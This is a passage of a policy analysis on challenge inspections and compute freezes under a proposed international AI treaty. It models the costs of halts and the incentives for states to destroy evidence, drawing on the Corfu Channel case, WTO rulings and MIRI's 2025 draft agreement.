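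If a treaty on AI required the accusing state to pay compensation whenever inspectors found nothing, an honest government might have to pay $112 million for a reasonable suspicion that turned out to be wrong, and a poor country could not afford to request a freeze. The suspected state might also invite suspicion to collect the money. A fund that all member states pay into could compensate the operator instead, and recover the money from the accusing state only if that state had acted in bad faith. The treaty would have to fix the price of computing time in advance, because published indexes disagree. SemiAnalysis prices an H100 at $2.82 an hour, 28 percent below Sarı's figure.

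A bond would work similarly. The accusing state would deposit money before the inspection and lose it if reviewers found abuse. To deter abuse, the bond must exceed the expected gain divided by the chance that reviewers will recognise it. If delaying a competitor is worth $100 million and reviewers recognise one abusive request in four, the bond must exceed $400 million. A large power might risk that much to slow a military rival, but most other countries could not raise it.

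Bonds and fees also make sense only if states would otherwise request too many inspections. No state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Tucker lists fear of a retaliatory request among the things that influence the decision. Charging for requests could discourage states further. But this record may not be a good guide to data centers, because a state abusing the right would gain much more from halting a rival's data center than from an inspection that left a chemical factory running.

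### Limits on number and length

START I relied on quotas, so neither side had to judge the other's motives. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could carry out 15 data checks and suspect-site inspections a year, with no more than two at any one facility. Each side also had a separate quota of ten inspections to count warheads on missiles, with no more than two at any one base, and could make three visits a year to facilities the other side said it had closed.

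With a limit of two five-day halts a year, a data center would lose at most 2.7 percent of its working time. For a site with 100,000 B300s, that would cost up to $224 million. If a rival used all 15 inspections on sites of that size, the halts would cost about $1.7 billion in total.

Under a quota of two inspections a year, the operator would know after the second that nobody could return until the new year, and a large cluster can carry out a forbidden training run in much less time than that. The treaty could allow further requests if the accusing state posted a bond. Equal quotas would also fall harder on the country with more chips, because it would lose more computing time in each halt. A limit on idle chip-hours, such as 1 percent of each country's declared total, would treat the two sides more evenly.

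Limiting the length of a halt would reduce the damage from every request, including abusive ones. At most START I bases, the restrictions lasted about nine hours. A nine-hour halt would cost $8.4 million instead of $112 million, but the inspectors would have to arrive and start work within that time.

A time limit also rewards a host that keeps inspectors waiting. In January 2017, Syria had ten days' notice of an OPCW inspection at Barzah, a research site near Damascus. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement, citing security concerns, and the team did not get in until February 25. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* suggests that Syria could have used those five weeks to move cylinders of chlorine, though nobody has shown that it did. The delay would have outlasted a five-day freeze. The time limit should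 therefore pause whenever the host is responsible for a delay.

### Freezing first and reviewing afterwards

Holding a review before the freeze gives a suspected state that knows about the review more time to destroy evidence. If the review takes 12 hours and the operator then needs an hour to freeze the site, the operator has 13 hours instead of one. By then, routine deletion might have removed every checkpoint that existed when the request arrived. During the review, the 40,000-chip site described earlier could also perform another 1.2 × 10²⁵ training operations, or 12 percent of a 10²⁶ limit.

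The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem. Inspectors keep preparing while the Council deliberates, so the review does not delay them. The accusing state need not name the site in its request, as long as the suspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. A suspected state that sits on the Council will learn at once that an inspection is coming, possibly days before the official notice, but it may not know where.

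Hiding the location would be less useful with data centers, because the request still has to describe the type and size of the site, and a country may have only a few clusters with 100,000 accelerators. A small panel could review the request in secret before anyone told the suspected government. This would not lengthen the notice gap unless somebody leaked the request, but both governments would have to trust the panel.

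The treaty could instead start the freeze as soon as the request arrived and let reviewers lift it later. If they took 12 hours to reject an abusive request, idling 100,000 B300s would waste $11 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many requests are genuine. If only one in ten were, the early halts would cost $112 million for each genuine case. That is a lot to pay for a 12-hour head start, especially since a dishonest operator would still have time to copy the weights, but it might be worthwhile if a forbidden run was about to finish.

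The cheaper measures, such as turning off automatic deletion, need no prior review, because even a hundred frivolous requests for them would cost less than one five-day halt. The operator could also stop only its large training jobs for the 12 hours the reviewers needed.

The treaty would have to say what happens to the halt if the reviewers cannot agree. If the halt ended unless they voted to extend it, the suspected state could end it with just enough allies to block a decision. If it continued unless they voted to end it, as a chemical inspection does, an abusive accuser could prolong it in the same way. Continuing seems better for a first request, because a mistaken halt would cost money but would not let a forbidden run finish. For a third request against the same site in a year, after two inspections had found nothing, the halt should probably end unless the reviewers voted to extend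 it.

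## When would a suspected party gain by breaking the freeze?

A guilty party gains by destroying evidence if the penalty it expects for the destruction is smaller than the penalty it expects to escape. Under the EU's competition rules, this can be true even when inspectors are certain to notice. A treaty could set a higher penalty, but that would deter destruction only if someone could detect it and was willing to punish it. International tribunals have been cautious about holding missing evidence against a government. Two recent proposals for AI inspections do not require a suspected state to preserve its data.

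### Comparing the penalties

Let F be the penalty for the underlying violation and P the penalty for destroying evidence. Let r be the chance that inspectors prove the violation if the evidence is intact, and s the chance that they prove it if the party has destroyed the evidence. Let q be the chance that they detect the destruction.

A guilty party that keeps the evidence expects to lose rF. If it destroys the evidence, it expects to lose sF for the violation and qP for the destruction. Destruction therefore pays when

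qP < (r − s)F.

Suppose a company in a cartel has a turnover of €10 billion and expects any fine to be the highest that EU law allows, which is 1 percent of turnover for obstruction (P = €100 million) and 10 percent for the cartel (F = €1 billion). The Commission has an 80 percent chance of proving the cartel with the messages on a manager's phone, and a 50 percent chance without them. If the company keeps the messages, its expected fine is €800 million. If it deletes them and the Commission is certain to notice, its expected fines are €500 million for the cartel and €100 million for the deletion, which is €200 million less in total.

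Under these ceilings, the fine for destroying records fails to deter even a party certain to be caught if destruction lowers the chance of proving the cartel by more than 10 percentage points. Destroying one decisive document could easily do that. IFF was fined only 0.15 percent of turnover. Against a maximum cartel fine, that would deter only if deleting the messages lowered the chance of proof by less than 1.5 percentage points. But cartel fines can fall well below their ceiling, which would reduce the gain from destroying records.

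The table gives the drop in the chance of proof, in percentage points, above which destruction pays.

| Chance of detecting the destruction | P is a tenth of F | P is half of F | P equals F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 | 90 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 100 |

If P equals F, the penalties cancel out and destruction pays when q is less than r − s. Doubling both penalties would then change nothing. A party that could cut the chance of proof from 80 percent (r) to 20 percent (s) would be deterred only if the chance of detection, q, was at least 60 percent. Sending hashes of logged records abroad as the work goes on could raise q to nearly 100 percent for those records, because inspectors would know what should exist. For a conversation that nobody logged, q might be 1 percent, and P would have to be 60 times F to deter the same party.

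The model also assumes that the penalties add up, which may not be possible between states. If the heaviest sanction is to take away all of a country's AI chips, a country that loses them for one offence cannot lose them again for the other. With the same numbers, the chance of detecting the destruction would then have to be at least 75 percent, assuming that this chance is independent of whether the violation is proved.

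### What the model leaves out

The inequality applies to a party that wants to hide something it has already done. A freeze also stops ongoing work, so breaking it has the further benefit of letting the party finish that work. If finishing a forbidden model is worth B to a government, it gains by breaking the freeze when qP < (r − s)F + B. A government that expects the model to give it a lasting military advantage might accept almost any penalty that other states could realistically impose. This makes a freeze harder to enforce than a duty to preserve old logs.

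Concern for its reputation can discourage a party from destroying records or encourage it to do so. A party that inspectors catch deleting files will struggle to persuade them of anything else, as Iraq did. But proof of the underlying violation would also damage its reputation, which gives it more reason to destroy the evidence.

The person who deletes evidence may not be the one who pays the fine. IFF's employee may have been worried about losing a job, while the company was the one fined. A prison sentence, such as the maximum of 20 years under American law, could deter an employee when a corporate fine would not. The threat of prison would do little at a data center whose own government had ordered the deletion, because the engineers might have more to fear from refusing.

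Finally, the model assumes that only guilty parties lose evidence. An innocent operator whose logging system breaks down may also face P, so raising the penalty to deter cheating also raises it for accidents.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, had to judge Albania on evidence from territory that only Albania controlled. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters on October 22, 1946. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, and a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two ships that left port a few days before the explosions. The court found that this evidence fell short of the certainty it required for "a charge of such exceptional gravity".

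Britain did better with its other argument, that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges did not accept that a state must know whatever happens in its waters, or that control of them shifted the burden of proof to Albania. But they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", because outsiders often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls. Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

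Several facts suggested that Albania knew about the mines. It watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers heard and saw it. Albania neither investigated the explosions nor protested the mining of its waters. By eleven votes to five, the court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

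In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could ever be enough to hold one state responsible to another. Judge Zoričić objected that the court did not know the date the mines were laid or the weather that night. He also thought that Albania's new government had too little diplomatic experience for anyone to infer much from its behaviour. An operator that mishandled its first inspection could also plead inexperience, perhaps truthfully.

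The court was more lenient about evidence that Britain withheld. It asked to see naval orders that might have shown whether the ships were there to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The court drew no adverse inference from this and judged the ships' purpose by their conduct, noting that they had not opened fire even after hitting the mines. A government that refused to hand over a data center's logs would probably also cite secrecy.

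Britain had also tried to secure the evidence itself. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes, and Britain later explained that somebody might otherwise have removed the mines. The court relied on what the sweep had found but unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges reasoned that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong only to the most powerful states. A state that suspects a forbidden training run therefore cannot count on a general right to enter another state to preserve the logs, so the treaty has to grant that right.

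Under the standard the ICJ applied to Albania, a gap in a data center's logs would not prove a violation by itself. Iraq's missing records alone would not have met that standard either. But a gap could help prove a violation if power readings, chip purchases and a defector's testimony supported the same conclusion.

### Canada's refusal to open its files

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel dealt with a more direct refusal in 1999. Brazil had complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional aircraft, partly through cheap loans from its export credit agency. The panel asked Canada for the terms on which the agency had financed one sale. Canada refused, saying that Brazil had not yet made a case that needed answering and that the rules for protecting confidential business information were inadequate. Canada had proposed those rules itself, and the panel had made only one change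 to them.

The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from such panels, rejected both excuses. It ruled that members have a duty to answer a panel's questions, because otherwise any member could stop a panel from finding the facts. If a member refuses, the panel may infer that the missing information would have hurt that member's case. This inference must follow reasonably from all the facts, including the refusal, and the Appellate Body did not regard it as a punishment.

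But the panel had declined to draw the inference, and the Appellate Body let that decision stand, though it said it might well have decided differently if it had heard the case first. Canada therefore broke its duty, kept the loan's terms secret and still avoided a finding against it on that loan, although Brazil was free to bring a new complaint. In the model's terms, detection was certain and P was zero.

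WTO panels have seldom drawn such inferences since, although the threat may persuade some governments to answer. The Appellate Body advised panels to warn a party expressly that its refusal may count against it. An AI treaty could include this warning in every inspection request, so that no government could later say it had not understood the risk.

A treaty can also give more definite instructions. Under an annex to the WTO's agreement on subsidies, which covers a different type of subsidy case, a panel "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate. The panel must consider whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the party tried to comply. That would protect an operator that had lost one log but handed over everything else.

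A government may draw only limited conclusions from a party's silence. Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO finds U.S. wrongly applies adverse facts available in win for Canada* reports on a later case about Canadian paper. American officials had discovered apparent subsidies that companies had not disclosed, treated the omission as a failure to cooperate, and raised import duties accordingly. A WTO panel broadly found the practice improper.

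### A broken freeze as a violation in itself

An AI treaty could avoid most of these arguments by making it a violation to break the freeze, whatever the lost evidence would have shown. The EU already treats broken seals this way, as it did in the E.ON case. Inspectors at a data center would then only need to show that a required record was missing or that a job had kept running after the deadline.

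Equipment also fails at honest sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Suppose an honest country receives all 20 every year for ten years, each with a two-day wait, and the logging system at each site fails about once a year. The chance of a failure during any one wait is about half a percent, but the chance of at least one failure over all 200 inspections is about two in three. Under a rule with no exceptions, this country would probably be condemned for something it did not do.

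A second, independent logging system would reduce that chance to less than 1 percent, because both would have to fail during the same two days, though a fault in shared software could still disable both. The treaty could also require operators to report every failure as it happens. An operator whose logs first failed an hour after the request would then have no believable explanation, unlike one that had reported six similar breakdowns over the past year, when no inspection was pending.

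The consequences should also depend on what inspectors can prove. When records are missing, the chips at that site could stay off until the operator restores the records or inspectors resolve their concerns another way. An innocent operator would lose expensive computing time, but its government would not be accused of building a forbidden model. Sanctions would require evidence that someone acted deliberately or other signs of a violation. This gives up some deterrence, since a cheating government could pass off one deletion as an accident, but it seems better than letting a failed disk start an international crisis.

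### The challenge article in MIRI's draft

The 2025 draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of an agreement governments could adopt.

Under Article X, the host state has 24 hours to open a suspected site. Other parties may watch the site during that time, and "officials from a Party" may inspect any people or vehicles that leave. This is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts people who are leaving. But the host is also a party, so its own officials could apparently carry out the checks. Article X contains no freeze and no duty to preserve data, so the operator could spend the 24 hours finishing a training run, sending the weights elsewhere over the network and deleting the logs.

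Other articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restrict how operators handle hardware at all times. A state must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. It may not destroy chips without supervision, and broken chips count as working until the coalition's technical body certifies that they are gone. These rules would stop a government from claiming that missing chips had been scrapped, but they don't protect data, which is easier to remove than chips.

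Two provisions come closer to a freeze on computing. A government that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, though a government that ordered the run would be unlikely to report itself. If the technical body cannot verify that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. This second rule would be a suitable response to missing logs because it applies whether or not anyone is guilty. It would work better if the draft also listed which records operators must keep and for how long.

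Declared clusters would be under continuous monitoring, possibly with inspectors on site, so a special freeze may have seemed unnecessary there. But challenge inspections are mostly useful for undeclared sites, which lack such monitoring. Adding a preservation duty to Article X would take only a sentence or two.

### Triggers that no government controls

A challenge inspection also requires someone to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They propose a new international inspectorate with a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and measurements that operators volunteer. An anomaly in a site's computing would automatically trigger an inspection, without a request from any state.

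An automatic trigger could shorten the notice gap, because no council would have to debate the request while one of its members warned the suspect. It could also start a preservation duty within seconds. However, the Uppsala proposal is only a short outline. It includes no freeze or preservation duty, and it does not name anyone who would act if a state ignored the trigger.

It is also unclear how sensitive the trigger should be. If the network checked 500 clusters once a day and wrongly flagged one check in a thousand, it would produce about 180 false alarms a year. If each of them stopped a large data center for five days, nobody would tolerate the system for long. False alarms would do little harm if the trigger only turned off automatic deletion. A government that knew the trigger's formula could also keep its power use just below the threshold, and one with something to hide would not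 volunteer measurements.

An international inspectorate would at least follow precedent. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. International bodies ran only 21 percent of the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that provided for challenges. These figures reflect only what the agreements provided for, so they do not show that such bodies succeed against a powerful state.

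### Who would punish the United States or China?

Under the 2025 draft, an Executive Council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending stronger action. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to switch off its own chips.

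An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It has a broader council of 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, and no country would have a veto. But in both versions the inspected state must approve the members of the inspection team, so a great power that lost the vote could still delay the inspection by objecting to the inspectors. It is also doubtful that the United States or China would join on those terms.

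Let e be the chance that other states impose a penalty once inspectors have established a breach. A veto lowers e, but e multiplies both P and F, so it cancels out of the basic inequality. A weak council therefore does not make destroying evidence more attractive relative to keeping it, because a state that keeps the evidence will probably escape punishment too.

The benefit of finishing the model stays the same when e, the chance of punishment, falls. Suppose P and F are each 100, finishing the model is worth 20, q is 90 percent, and destroying evidence cuts the chance of proof from 80 to 20 percent. If punishment is certain, a state that breaks the freeze expects to lose 90 and gain 80, so it should obey. If there is only an even chance of punishment, it expects to lose 45 and gain 50, so it is better off breaking the freeze.

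Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. A party should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but it does not need the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. In practice, the United States and China would enforce the agreement against each other.

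The draft does not settle whether missing logs would count as credible evidence. If they did, a technical failure could become grounds for an attack on a nuclear-armed country, but otherwise a state could delete the logs and leave its rival without enough evidence to act. The draft also asks parties not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, which is a lot to expect of a government whose data center has just been bombed. Sanctions are a more believable threat, though each country would also hurt itself by cutting off trade with the other.

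MIRI's commentary mentions a less violent option as a way to discourage countries from leaving the agreement. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. The same switches could enforce a freeze without a vote. However, they would not work on chips at a secret site, and either government could use them to disable the chips of a rival that had followed the rules. A switch that only paused the chips for a few days would be easier to accept, and it would still prevent a declared cluster from finishing a forbidden run before the inspectors arrived.
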